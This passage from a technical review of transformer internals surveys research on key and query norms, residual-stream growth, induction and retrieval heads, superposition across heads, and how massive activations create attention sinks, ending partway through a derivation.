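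Tao and colleagues tested whether models use the differences in key length. In models with 190 million parameters, they swapped key lengths between tokens at the same position in different texts, leaving the keys' directions unchanged. The loss, which measures the error in predicting the next token, rose by 0.188 in a standard model and by only 0.00012 in one with QK-Norm. The standard model evidently relies on key lengths, but this doesn't show that models need them, because the QK-Norm model had the lower validation loss before the swap (4.10 against 4.19). With 7 billion parameters, the two designs performed almost equally. The results of the swap are not broken down by layer.

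The available detail on queries is about individual coordinates, which the compression literature calls channels. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports that the range of query values differs greatly between channels, with particularly large ranges in several of them. Queries matter for compressing the KV cache, even though it does not store them, because the dot product multiplies each key coordinate by the matching query coordinate. An error in a key channel therefore changes the attention score more where the query is large. This finding does not show whether queries get longer or shorter with depth.

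### Keys

*Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) proposes a method for finding the keys with the highest scores and also measures keys by layer. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a short technical prompt, let it generate 128 tokens, and recorded every key. The model has 28 layers with four sets of keys each, so the 193 token positions produced 21,616 key vectors.

Key norms ranged from 0.37 to 923, with a mean of 40.0 and a standard deviation of 100.1. This large spread indicates that a minority of very long keys pull the averages up. The average norm differed by a factor of 17 between layers, compared with 2.5 between heads and 1.4 between token positions. The median, which is much less sensitive to very long keys, also grew substantially with depth.

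The result comes from one model and one prompt. Part of the trend may also have no effect on attention, because shorter queries could offset the longer keys. Multiplying the two norms would remove this ambiguity, since their product determines the highest score a query and key can reach. Unlike Llama models, Qwen2.5 also adds a learned constant vector to every key in a head. Without the rotation that encodes position, this constant would shift all of a query's scores equally and cancel in the softmax. With the rotation it does not cancel completely, but some of the extra key length may still have little influence on where the model attends.

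The variation in key length within a head is easier to interpret. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) measured the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, in four GPT-2 models and five Pythia models on 150 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens. This coefficient stays the same if every key becomes ten times longer. For keys with 64 random, independent entries, its expected value is about $1/\sqrt{128} = 0.09$. All nine models exceeded the value for random keys, so older models also have keys of distinctly different lengths. However, each model's figure is an average over layers, so it cannot be used to tell which layers vary most.

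### Large coordinates in keys and values

Keys tend to have a few channels with much larger entries than the rest, and the same channels are large from token to token. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), an overview of compression methods, explains why this makes keys harder to compress. Compression rounds each number to one of a few levels. If 16 levels are spaced evenly from −80 to 80 to cover an entry of 80, neighbouring levels are more than 10 apart, and entries between −1 and 1 that are rounded with the same levels lose almost all their detail. The KVQuant method therefore gives each key channel its own scale, shared by all tokens. For values, which lack persistent large channels, it uses one scale per token.

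The large key channels appear to come more from the model's weights than from the text. *PatternKV* (2025) compared keys computed from a token's initial vector alone with keys computed from the full residual stream, which also carries context. The large channels were already present in the keys computed from the initial vector. Context mainly increased the overall magnitude and range of the keys and left the pattern of large channels intact.

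In *XQuant* (2025), researchers split the key matrix into input directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and measured the inputs along each one. In every layer of several models, the outliers all fell along the first, most amplified direction. The researchers believe that the rest of the multiplication spreads these outliers over several channels, producing the large key coordinates. They found no similar structure for values. Outlier keys are therefore not confined to one part of the stack in these models, but this result does not show whether the outliers grow from layer to layer.

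It also matters whether keys are measured before or after the rotary position embedding. This rotation mixes pairs of channels by an amount that depends on the token's position, so a coordinate that is consistently large before the rotation may not be afterwards. The rotation preserves each key's norm, so measurements taken before and after it can give the same norms but different numbers of outlier coordinates.

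*Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* reports that the channels of a value contribute more equally to the loss than those of a key, and are less correlated with one another. There is less evidence about how value norms change with depth. The earlier example from Llama-3.2-3B implies that values have larger norms in layer 28, the last, than in layer 1. However, two layers are too few to show the trend across depth, and a smaller output matrix in layer 28 could offset the difference.

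### Query and key weights

The weight matrices that produce queries and keys are easier to study than the vectors, because this requires no input text. The blog post *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads* compares these matrices in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Mistral families. In GPT-2 small, the spread of the query weights narrows with depth, although heads in the same layer differ by about as much as the total change across layers. In GPT-2 XL, the spread narrows through the middle layers and widens again towards the output.

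A companion post, *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, examines the product of the query and key matrices. The product is better to compare than the separate matrices because it does not depend on how training divided a scale factor between them. The measured value is the square of the largest factor by which the product can amplify an input. It is highest in the early layers, falls through about the first half of the network and then levels off, with a similar pattern in all the model families.

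Both posts are marked as unfinished, and the second contains an error. It puts the end of the decline at about layer 18 of a model it describes as GPT-2 small, which has only 12 layers.

These weight profiles do not show that attention scores are largest in early layers, because a query depends on the learned gain that first multiplies the input and on the input's direction, as well as on the matrix. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, but the spread of the query and key weights is 5 to 10 times smaller in Mistral. The first post suggests that the two models may scale their scores differently. Larger gains in Mistral could also compensate. In either case, Mistral's queries need not be 5 to 10 times shorter. The falling weight profiles are also compatible with the rising key norms in Qwen2.5, which are a different quantity in a different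 model.

### Stream growth in GPT-2 XL

The size of the residual stream determines how much difference an attention output makes. In 2023, two interpretability researchers ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, and recorded the norm of the stream at every layer. From layer 5 to layer 41, it grew by about 4.5% per layer. Over those 36 steps, the growth compounds to

$$1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$$

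A vector that is 5% as long as the residual stream at layer 5 is only about 1% as long as the stream at layer 41. A block at layer 41 therefore has to write a vector about five times as long to have the same relative effect.

Later blocks in GPT-2 XL added larger outputs to the residual stream. Feed-forward output grew at roughly the same rate as the stream. Attention output was smaller and followed the same trend until about layer 30, then fell behind.

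Each block reads a copy of the stream rescaled to a fixed length, so it is not obvious why the outputs grow with depth. The researchers considered two explanations. Later layers might have weights that produce larger outputs whatever they read. Alternatively, the rescaled copy might still contain some property that increases with depth, such as the number of features (directions that represent something in the text). For example, if a block writes one unit vector for each feature it detects, and these vectors are perpendicular, an input with one feature would produce an output of length 1, while an input of the same length with two features would produce an output of length 1.41.

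#### Tests of the two explanations

To test the first explanation for attention, the researchers multiplied each head's value and output matrices and calculated the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). These norms grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention output. The biases, constants added to the output, were negligible until the last few layers.

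This is good evidence that growth is built into the weights, but it does not explain the actual size of the outputs. When the researchers passed random vectors through the matrices of all 25 heads in a layer and added the results, the sum was five times longer than the real attention output. This may be because the test skipped the mixing step, in which a real head averages values from several tokens and those values can partly cancel.

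The researchers gave the feed-forward blocks random inputs of the same size at every layer. From layer 30 to layer 43, the outputs grew at the same rate as those from real inputs, which again supports the first explanation. No single matrix or bias in the block grew at that rate, but the share of active neurons (the block's internal units) rose with depth, most clearly from layer 5 to about layer 20. Random inputs activated about four times as many neurons as real inputs did, so they are an imperfect substitute.

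In *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), Beren Millidge and Eric Winsor had already reported a pattern in the weights that fits the first explanation. The output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks, which write to the residual stream, grow with depth, while the query, key and feed-forward input matrices, which read from it, have stable norms. Later layers can therefore write more without longer queries and keys. However, the feed-forward test shows that larger output matrices do not fully explain the pattern in GPT-2 XL.

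#### Why a model might let its stream grow

The two researchers preferred an explanation based on how hard it is to erase a feature. To remove a feature, a block has to write its exact opposite, but the rescaled copy does not show the feature's true size. A feature of length 10 in a stream of length 100 looks the same as a feature of length 20 in a stream of length 200, but the block would need to write −10 in the first case and −20 in the second. It is easier to make new features slightly larger, because the old ones then count for less after normalisation.

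They offered this as a guess. One objection is that training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which should discourage a steady increase in weight size. However, many training programs exempt the normalisation gains from this penalty, so a model can use the gains to increase its outputs without incurring the penalty.

Two exceptions bear on this account. The first token's norm rises very steeply in the early layers, flattens out, and declines near the end. Because this token cannot attend to any other, its stream depends only on which token it is. A model could therefore learn the exact size of what it has to cancel, which is consistent with the account. The second exception is harder to reconcile with it. In some models from EleutherAI, a research group that trained the Pythia and GPT-Neo families, the norm of the stream falls in the later layers. The researchers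 suggested that these models can predict the scale of the stream well enough to erase features. If so, only some transformers have difficulty erasing them.

Overshadowing is also slow. At 4.5% growth per layer, a write still has about 41% of its original relative size after 20 layers. A later experiment on GPT-2 XL limited how many preceding layers' writes each block could read. As the limit increased, the loss fell from nearly 9 to about its normal value of 3.14, with the steepest improvement between 10 and 25 layers. This overstates how far back a typical layer needs to read, because a limit of 25 layers leaves the first 25 layers unaffected. Even so, reading from only a few preceding layers was not enough to keep the loss near normal.

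### From write size to stream growth

The length of the stream after a write depends on the size of the write and on its direction. If $r$ is the relative write size and $c$ is the cosine between the write and the stream, then

$$\frac{\lVert h + a \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} = \sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}$$

A write needs a relative size of only 0.045 to grow the stream by 4.5% if it points in the same direction as the stream ($c = 1$), but about 0.30 if it is perpendicular ($c = 0$). The relative sizes of the outputs in GPT-2 XL fell between these two values, so on the whole the outputs must have pointed partly in the stream's direction.

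A write can also erase part of the stream and still make it longer. A write with a relative size of 0.3 lengthens the stream by 1.5% if its cosine with the stream is −0.1, and by 7.2% if the cosine is +0.1. Growth in the stream's length is therefore a poor measure of how much a layer changes it.

### The mid-depth drop in Llama 3.1

Csordás and colleagues measured the size of the residual stream and of each block's output in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. The stream grew rapidly with depth, and the outputs grew more slowly. The size of the outputs relative to the stream was fairly constant in the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and increased again only in the last few layers. The 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions showed similar patterns.

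The direction of the writes changed at the same depth. In layer 1, the cosine between the writes and the stream was close to zero, which the researchers interpret as the layer bringing in new information from neighbouring tokens. The cosine was mostly positive for the next few layers and then mostly negative for the rest of the first half, which suggests that those layers erase part of the stream. Around the middle, it abruptly became positive. So in the second half, attention writes less relative to the stream, and its writes tend to strengthen what is already there.

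Both measures change suddenly at the same depth, which is more informative than either change alone. Steady growth of the stream would reduce the relative size of later writes gradually, as in the arithmetic for GPT-2 XL, and would not by itself change the sign of the cosine. The computation therefore seems to change in some way in the middle of these models. Small writes can still matter, though. When Csordás and colleagues skipped late layers, the model's prediction for the current token changed considerably.

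The measurements also don't show why the attention output becomes small relative to the residual stream. Heads may put more weight on a sink token whose value vector has a small norm, the value vectors of ordinary tokens may partly cancel, or the output matrix may have weights too small for the attention output to grow as fast as the stream. Distinguishing these causes would require the attention weights and the transformed value vectors from the same layers and texts.

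Qwen 3 models show less of this drop. Their later layers make steadier relative contributions, especially in the 14-billion-parameter version, and in the 32-billion-parameter version the early layers contribute less than the late ones. The sharp fall in write size is therefore well supported for Llama 3.1 but does not hold for all pre-norm models. The change in direction is more general, since the cosines followed a broadly similar course in all the Llama and Qwen models tested.

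### Growth in other recent models

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured stream growth in three models while describing mathematically how a token's stream changes from layer to layer. They report the total growth across the layers they analysed and the growth factor per layer. The last column of the table shows how many layers are needed to reach that total at the stated rate.

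| Model | Layers in the model | Total growth | Growth factor per layer | Layers needed at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 4.3 | 1.111 | 13.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 1.5 | 1.077 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 4.4 | 1.326 | 5.3 |

The totals and the rates cannot both describe steady growth over the full depth of each model. At the stated rates, GPT-2 small would need more layers than it has to reach its total, and Qwen3-8B-Base would grow more than 20,000-fold over its 36 layers. The totals show that the residual stream grew in all three models, but they do not support ranking the models by growth from input to output.

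Gemma-2-2B had the lowest total growth. Gemma 2 models normalise each block's output as well as its input, which may limit how much a block can add to the residual stream. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the three models differ in many other ways and the analysed ranges may not match.

Dhor and Chen also fitted a linear model to the changes between layers, with the logarithm of the stream's norm as one of the inputs. The largest growth factors in the fitted models were 1.137, 1.107 and 1.291, within a few per cent of the measured factors per layer. A simple rule for moving from one layer to the next can therefore capture the growth, but this does not show whether the growth comes from the attention or the feed-forward blocks.

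### Gains that increase with depth

The size of a block's output can also depend on its layer through normalisation gains, the learned factors that multiply the block's normalised input. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) examines these gains in 16 language models from nine families. In LLaMA-2 7B, the paper's main example, the average gain before the feed-forward block rises almost continuously from the first layer to the last.

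The direction of the list also changes. When the researchers projected the lists from all layers onto a plane, successive layers traced an arc of about 143 degrees. This is the angle in the projection, not the angle between the first and last lists in their original space. About 99% of the coordinates rose in the same way, and the remaining 1% produced the change in direction.

Srivastava and Kanan conclude that the gains encode depth, much as other parts of a transformer encode a token's position in the text. The measurements fit this idea, but they also fit the simpler explanation that larger gains may just help later feed-forward blocks write enough to affect a longer stream. This is consistent with larger weights causing the growth, and each layer has its own weights, so it needs no signal to indicate its depth. Anything that increases steadily from layer to layer could identify the layer,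 whether or not the model uses it that way.

The result also has limited bearing on attention, because the trend is strongest before feed-forward blocks and weaker before attention blocks. A gain before attention affects queries, keys and values together. In a layer without QK-Norm or biases, doubling all of these gains would double the length of the queries and keys and quadruple the attention scores, making attention far more concentrated. Gains before feed-forward blocks can increase without affecting the attention weights in the same layer.

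### Density of the stream

Larger streams also appear to be denser, meaning that more of their coordinates are active. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the last token's stream in 1,000 text samples as it passed through Llama 3.1 8B. They measured all 4,096 coordinates before every attention and feed-forward block, which gave 64 measurements per sample. Most coordinates had small values in the early layers and grew with depth. They also tended to keep the same sign from layer to layer, and the correlation between their values in successive measurements was above 0.8 even near the input.

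The continuity is expected because each block only adds to the stream. The increase in density is harder to interpret because the whole stream grows. Suppose its coordinates follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and a coordinate counts as inactive if its absolute value is below 0.1. With a standard deviation of 0.1, about 68% are inactive. If every coordinate becomes ten times larger, only 8% are inactive, even though their relative sizes have not changed.

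Averaging could also make later layers look denser. Fernando and Guitchounts described density using the mean of each coordinate over the 1,000 samples. A coordinate that is +5 in half the samples and −5 in the other half has a mean of zero, although it is active in all of them. If more coordinates have the same sign across samples in later layers, the means will look denser even when the individual streams do not.

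Other evidence of increasing density comes from different vectors. The rising share of active neurons in GPT-2 XL was measured inside the feed-forward block, not in the stream or the attention output. Csordás and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which activations changed from sparse to dense around the middle of the network, close to where relative write size falls in Llama 3.1. To test whether the stream itself becomes denser, researchers could compute the Hoyer sparsity of each sample's stream before averaging. Hoyer sparsity does not change when every coordinate grows by the same factor, and computing it before averaging would prevent opposite signs in different samples from canceling.

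## What attention heads do at different depths

Researchers use circuit analysis to study what a head does for the model, which entropy and vector norms don't show. Circuit analysis traces how particular heads and feed-forward blocks combine to produce a behaviour. It often starts from attention maps, which show the weight each token gives to every earlier one. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that these maps show only correlations. Showing that a head causes a behaviour requires an intervention, such as removing the head and checking what changes.

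### Why induction takes two layers

Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head attends from the second A back to B and makes B more likely as the next token. Elhage and colleagues described this circuit in 2021.

An induction head can't do this alone. In layer 1, the key at B depends only on B and its position, so nothing marks B as the token that followed A. An earlier head has to write that into the stream first. Take the sequence A B C A:

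| Position | Token | Content of the stream after a previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B | B, preceded by A |
| 3 | C | C, preceded by B |
| 4 | A | A, preceded by C |

In a later layer, the induction head's query at position 4 matches only the key at position 2, which contains "preceded by A". If the match adds 5 to the score and every other score is 0, position 2 gets 98% of the weight. If the earlier head had not written "preceded by A" at position 2, all four scores would be 0 and each position would get 25%. The value at position 2 carries B, which the output matrix converts into a higher probability of B. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this K-composition, because the earlier head's output reaches the later head through the later head's keys.

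Experiments that remove heads support both steps. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they show that induction heads help small attention-only models learn from their context. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) tested the first step in six masked diffusion models with two or three layers. These models fill in hidden tokens and can read the text on both sides of them. In the first layer, removing the previous-token head or its mirror image, a next-token head, reduced induction the most, and removing the other heads had much less effect.

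In an induction circuit, the previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head, but neither has to be at a particular depth. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) used attention maps to classify 192 heads in one model and found previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 and all five induction heads in layer 12. This model computes each token's keys and values from one compressed vector, and the paper suggests that this makes the induction heads cluster. It did not test this explanation by comparing the model with an otherwise identical one that lacks the compression.

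In a broader survey, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) examined 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They gave each model a random 50-token sequence followed by a copy of it. For each token in the copy, they measured how much attention each head gave to the token that came after its earlier occurrence. The highest-scoring 2% of heads were mostly in the early-middle layers. Random tokens make this a stricter test than ordinary text, where a head could attend from "Harry" to "Potter" just because the two words often occur together.

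These locations come from attention maps. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used path patching, which removes one head's output and lets the change reach the prediction only by routes that avoid other attention heads. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, one head in layer 6 scored 4.00 for its contribution to induction, and no other head scored above 0.89. Two heads, in layers 4 and 10, worked against induction, with scores below −1. Path patching cannot measure the part that previous-token heads play in the circuit, because their effect passes through later attention heads.

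### Literal and looser matching

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for visualising attention heads and uses it to find induction heads at all depths of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger language model from Anthropic. Induction heads in early layers often copy literally, attending to whatever followed an exact earlier match. From the middle layers on, they match more loosely. Some match words across languages, a word with its opposite, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

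One of these heads matches words that rhyme. At "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. It then copied the line break, just as a literal induction head would have, so only the query-key matching was looser.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) seems to find the opposite order. Heads that copy meaningful units were concentrated in the mid-early layers, while heads that copy individual tokens were scattered and more likely to appear late. The paper scores heads by patching, or inserting a head's output from one run into another and measuring how the prediction changes.

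The two results can both be true, because *HeadVis* sorts heads by how they match and the dual-route paper sorts them by what they copy. The rhyme head matches loosely and copies a single token, so it could count as a loose head in the first scheme and a token copier in the second. The two papers also studied different models. The shift from literal matching in early layers to looser matching in later ones is therefore best taken as a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is based on maps and attributions, since Luger and colleagues did not remove the heads.

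Yin and Steinhardt also located heads that carry a summary of the task when a prompt demonstrates it with examples, which they call function vector heads. To identify them, they gave a model ten examples with the answers shuffled, replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The heads with the strongest effect were slightly deeper than the induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that these deeper heads perform a more abstract computation, but call this speculative.

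### Why a head selects a token

An attention map shows where a head attends without giving the reason. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover part of the reason by splitting the attention score into smaller terms. They first use a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a stream vector as a sum of a few features. Each feature is a direction $u_f$, such as one for "first name", with a strength $a_f$ at each token. Ignoring position, constant terms and whatever the autoencoder fails to capture, the score becomes

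$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{f}\sum_{g} a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\; u_f W_Q W_K^{\top} u_g^{\top}$$

Each term pairs one feature of the attending token $i$ with one feature of the attended token $j$. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs raised or lowered the score. In the A B C A example, the large term pairs "the token is A" at position 4 with "preceded by A" at position 2.

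Kamath and colleagues studied a text that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, where Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Earlier heads moved information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", producing a feature for "the last token was Aunt". The later heads that retrieved "Sally" appeared to combine two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle.

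These earlier heads' attention scores came mainly from a "first name" feature on "Sally" and a "title before a name" feature on "Aunt", so the heads attended to the previous token at least partly because of its content. The analysis leaves out position, which may also have contributed. On an attention map, these heads would look like previous-token heads.

The researchers tested the account of the later heads by suppressing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys at "Sally", in roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". When they also held the attention of all the other heads fixed, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. This suggests that other heads normally compensate when some stop attending.

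A single attention weight can have several causes. When "Aunt Mary Sue" replaced "Aunt Sally", one pair of features matched "Mary" with "the token after Mary", while another matched "name of an aunt or uncle" on both the query and key sides. The cross terms between the two pairs were weak.

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports something similar in GPT-2 small. In layer 11, different query features drew attention to the same "name" feature, including one active on titles and another active on words such as prepositions. Layers 3, 7 and 11 each had about 69 million possible combinations of a query feature, a key feature and a head. The researchers could delete more than 99.9% of these, leaving 25,000 to 51,000 per layer, and still reproduce the layer's attention accurately. Many of the deleted combinations involved features that were never active, so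 the reduction is less dramatic than it sounds.

#### When the token is a poor guide

Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows why attention maps become harder to read above the early layers. In a text about a trip to Zambia, this mid-layer head put 0.87 of the attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on an unrelated word, "a". The largest term in the attention score paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambian feature. The Zambian feature had reached "a" through a head in an earlier layer that attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity.

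Luger and colleagues suspected that the head links a place with something that does not belong to it. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one city wrongly included. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own cities. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" in the Zambian text, the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used each of the other 51 African countries instead, the median was 0.27, so a mismatch explains only part of the original 0.87. These tests change the input and not the model, so they are good evidence for what makes the head attend but provide little evidence about what the model uses the head for.

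Attribution also has limits. It explains attention scores, but a token's attention weight also depends on the scores of every other visible token. Feature pairs found in a few examples also may not predict how a head behaves on new ones. For example, when the model reads 1776 as the tokens "1" and "776", one early head attends from "776" to "1". Attributions suggested that it did the same for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested all of them, the strong attention stopped at 1986.

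### Broad heads, retrieval heads and heads at rest

Some heads collect information from many tokens, like the four broad heads that Chen et al. found in the first two layers of Qwen3-0.6B. He et al. found a different broad pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where all later tokens in a sentence attend to words that set its topic, such as the presidency or medication instructions. They suggest that this keeps the topic available for later predictions, but did not test this. They give examples but no layer-by-layer profile, so heads may gather information broadly well beyond the first layers.

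Retrieval heads find a particular piece of information in a long text. To detect them, researchers hide an answer among irrelevant passages, ask the model for it, and count how often each head attends to the token in the answer that the model is copying at that moment. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes this procedure, which labels every head above a chosen threshold a retrieval head. *DySCO* (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of heads typically qualify.

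Retrieval heads and induction heads overlap. When an induction head processes the sequence A B ... A, it attends from the second A to B. If the model then outputs B, the head has attended to an earlier copy of the generated token, which is what the retrieval test counts. The test can miss heads that find a relevant passage by its meaning without copying from it, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out.

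The depth of retrieval heads is less well established than that of induction heads. Fu found mostly uniform attention in layers 1 and 2, so those layers are unlikely to contain many retrieval heads. One mid-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku does a related job, copying content that the model has already marked as relevant, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues think this may be one general function, but they could not describe it precisely enough to test it.

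When a text has no repetitions, an induction head can attend to a sink instead. Its output is then small because the sink's value vector is short. In GPT-2 small, one query feature, active on many tokens, made several heads attend to the start-of-text marker. The bilinear dictionary project interprets this feature as a possible signal for switching heads off. He and colleagues show examples of sink behaviour in layers 5, 8 and 11 of Pythia-160M, which fits the earlier finding that sinks are weak only in the early layers. Heads often attend to a sink only temporarily, so the same head may act as an induction head at one token and attend to a sink at the next.

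### Is a head the right unit?

A head can have several functions, although all these labels imply that it has only one. The head that joins the two halves of 1776 has at least three. It also joins the pieces of long words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret", and it attends from each line break to the previous one, which helps the model track line width. Luger and colleagues found that the head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three uses. *Beyond Components* (2025) breaks a head's weight matrices into independent directions and similarly finds that several directions within a single head have their own functions.

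What an attention head does can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models and found that many function vector heads began as induction heads, then lost that behaviour as the new one developed. These heads may have switched roles, or they may have kept induction and added new roles, so that induction made up a smaller share of their attention. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation, partly because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still substantially hurt performance.

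#### One function in several heads

He et al. argue for attention superposition, in which a layer performs more functions than it has heads. Some functions would then be spread over several heads, while each head would hold parts of several functions. They trained a replacement for each attention layer, called low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), that reproduces the layer's output using many small units, each of which can write in only one direction. In Pythia-160M, the replacement has about 6,000 units per layer in place of 12 heads, and only 64 are active at any token.

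They then calculated how many of the original heads it takes to account for more than 90% of each unit. One head was enough for about half the units. A quarter needed two heads, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. One unit performs induction only for the word "you", and two induction heads in layer 6 contribute almost equally to it.

These proportions depend on the method. Because a Lorsa unit writes in one direction, a function that writes in many directions has to appear as many units. Luger and colleagues give ordinary copying as an example and suggest that it might be better understood as one behaviour. The "you" unit may therefore be part of a general induction function rather than a separate function.

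Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found stronger causal evidence that heads share a function. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple components, which can extend across all the heads in a layer. In layer 2, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and other heads also attend to it, but less. Removing one component of the query weights sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query component made no visible difference.

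The heads appear to read largely different information from the recent tokens rather than simply duplicating each other, though the evidence for this is weak. Using several heads may let the layer carry forward more information than one head could.

Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term superposition for layers that spread their functions over a smaller number of heads, so shared work alone does not qualify. Luger and colleagues instead require a behaviour that is hard to understand from any single head but becomes clear when several are viewed together, and they know of no confirmed case in a real large language model. The previous-token result does not meet this standard because the main head is easy to interpret alone. The model is also tiny. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that such decompositions have been done only on models of up to about 100 million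 parameters. There is good evidence that one head can do several jobs and that several heads can share one, but how much superposition large models contain is still unknown.

### What this does to layer averages

Some features of the entropy profiles fit what heads do at the same depth. Previous-token heads have narrow attention and appear early, and LLaMA3.2-1B has its lowest entropy in layers 2 and 3, although the appearance of attention sinks could also explain that. The second region of broad attention, in the middle layers, is harder to explain because the induction heads found around there concentrate on a few tokens when the context contains a match.

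A layer's average entropy also depends on how many of its heads do each job. Suppose 12 of a layer's 16 heads put most of their attention on a sink token and have an entropy of 0.4 nats, while the other four gather context and have an entropy of 4 nats. The layer's average is 1.3 nats, or about 3.7 effective tokens, which matches none of its heads. If three of the sink heads start gathering context, the average rises to about 2 nats, even though the entropy for each job stays the same.

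Looking at individual heads does not fully solve this, because each head's figure is an average over tokens. The head that gives 60% of its attention to the previous token might put 0.6 there at every step and spread the rest evenly over 100 other tokens, giving an entropy of 2.5 nats. Or it might attend only to the previous token at 60% of steps and spread its attention evenly over those 100 tokens at the rest. The average weight on the previous token would be the same, but the average entropy would be 1.8 nats.

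Layer averages are still valid measures of how concentrated attention is, but they don't show which jobs a layer performs. Superposition makes it harder to assign those jobs to heads, though it may not explain why the averages differ between layers. In Pythia-160M, the only model for which He and colleagues counted how many heads share each unit, the proportions showed no clear trend with depth.

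## How oversized activations produce attention sinks in the middle layers

In many decoder-only language models, a few coordinates of the first token's residual stream become hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual within the first few layers. These values, called massive activations, persist through the middle layers and usually shrink near the output. In those middle layers, the first token is also an attention sink for many heads.

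Sun and colleagues trace how massive activations lead to attention sinks, mainly in Llama 2 7B, and check their findings in other Llama and Qwen models. In their account, early attention turns the first token's residual stream towards a particular direction, and a feed-forward block greatly amplifies vectors that point that way. Normalisation then turns the huge vector into an input that is almost the same in every text. In some heads, most queries match the key computed from that input, so they attend strongly to the first token.

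### Why it happens to the first token

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head. Its mixed value is therefore just its own value, and the attention output becomes

$$a_1 = x_1 \sum_{\text{heads}} W_V W_O$$

The sum contains only trained weights, so the attention block applies the same linear map to the first token in every text. For later tokens, the output also depends on the context. Training can therefore shape the early weights to push almost any first token towards one direction, which Sun and colleagues call the trigger direction.

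Researchers placed every vocabulary item in first position in seven models to test whether the token's identity matters. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations there, but the same items rarely did so at later positions. The few exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training data. Their embeddings were still close to their starting values, probably because training had seldom updated them.

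Full stops and line breaks can also develop massive activations later in a text. Their initial vectors are nearly parallel to the learned gains in the normalisation step, which makes their normalised vectors unusually long. These tokens then attend mostly to themselves in several early heads, so the attention block processes them much as it does the first token.

Experiments with repeated tokens support the idea that isolation from other tokens matters. If a text repeats one token, all its value vectors in a head are identical, so their weighted average is the same whatever the weights, and every position receives the same attention output as the first. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tested five models on such texts and found a sink ratio of zero for the first token, using a threshold of 0.3. Inserting a single different token raised the ratio to 0.68–0.80 in Llama 2 7B, 0.69–0.80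 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.42–0.55 in Qwen2-7B, but it stayed near zero in Pythia-1B.

### How a feed-forward block amplifies the token

The feed-forward block in a Llama model multiplies its normalised input $x$ by two matrices, passes one result through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. A third matrix converts the products back to the width of the stream:

$$m = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(x W_{\text{gate}}) \odot x W_{\text{up}}\big)\, W_{\text{down}}$$

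SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged (an input of 5 gives 4.97). Sun and colleagues found that it has little effect on the first token in the block that creates the massive activations. Each output coordinate is then approximately a sum of products of two projections of $x$. In the coordinates that become massive, the two projections in the most important pairs are nearly parallel, so their products behave like squares.

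More precisely, each output coordinate $k$ is approximately a quadratic function of $x$, described by a symmetric matrix. In the massive coordinates, this matrix has one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ far larger than the rest, with a unit eigenvector $s$. Since normalisation gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$,

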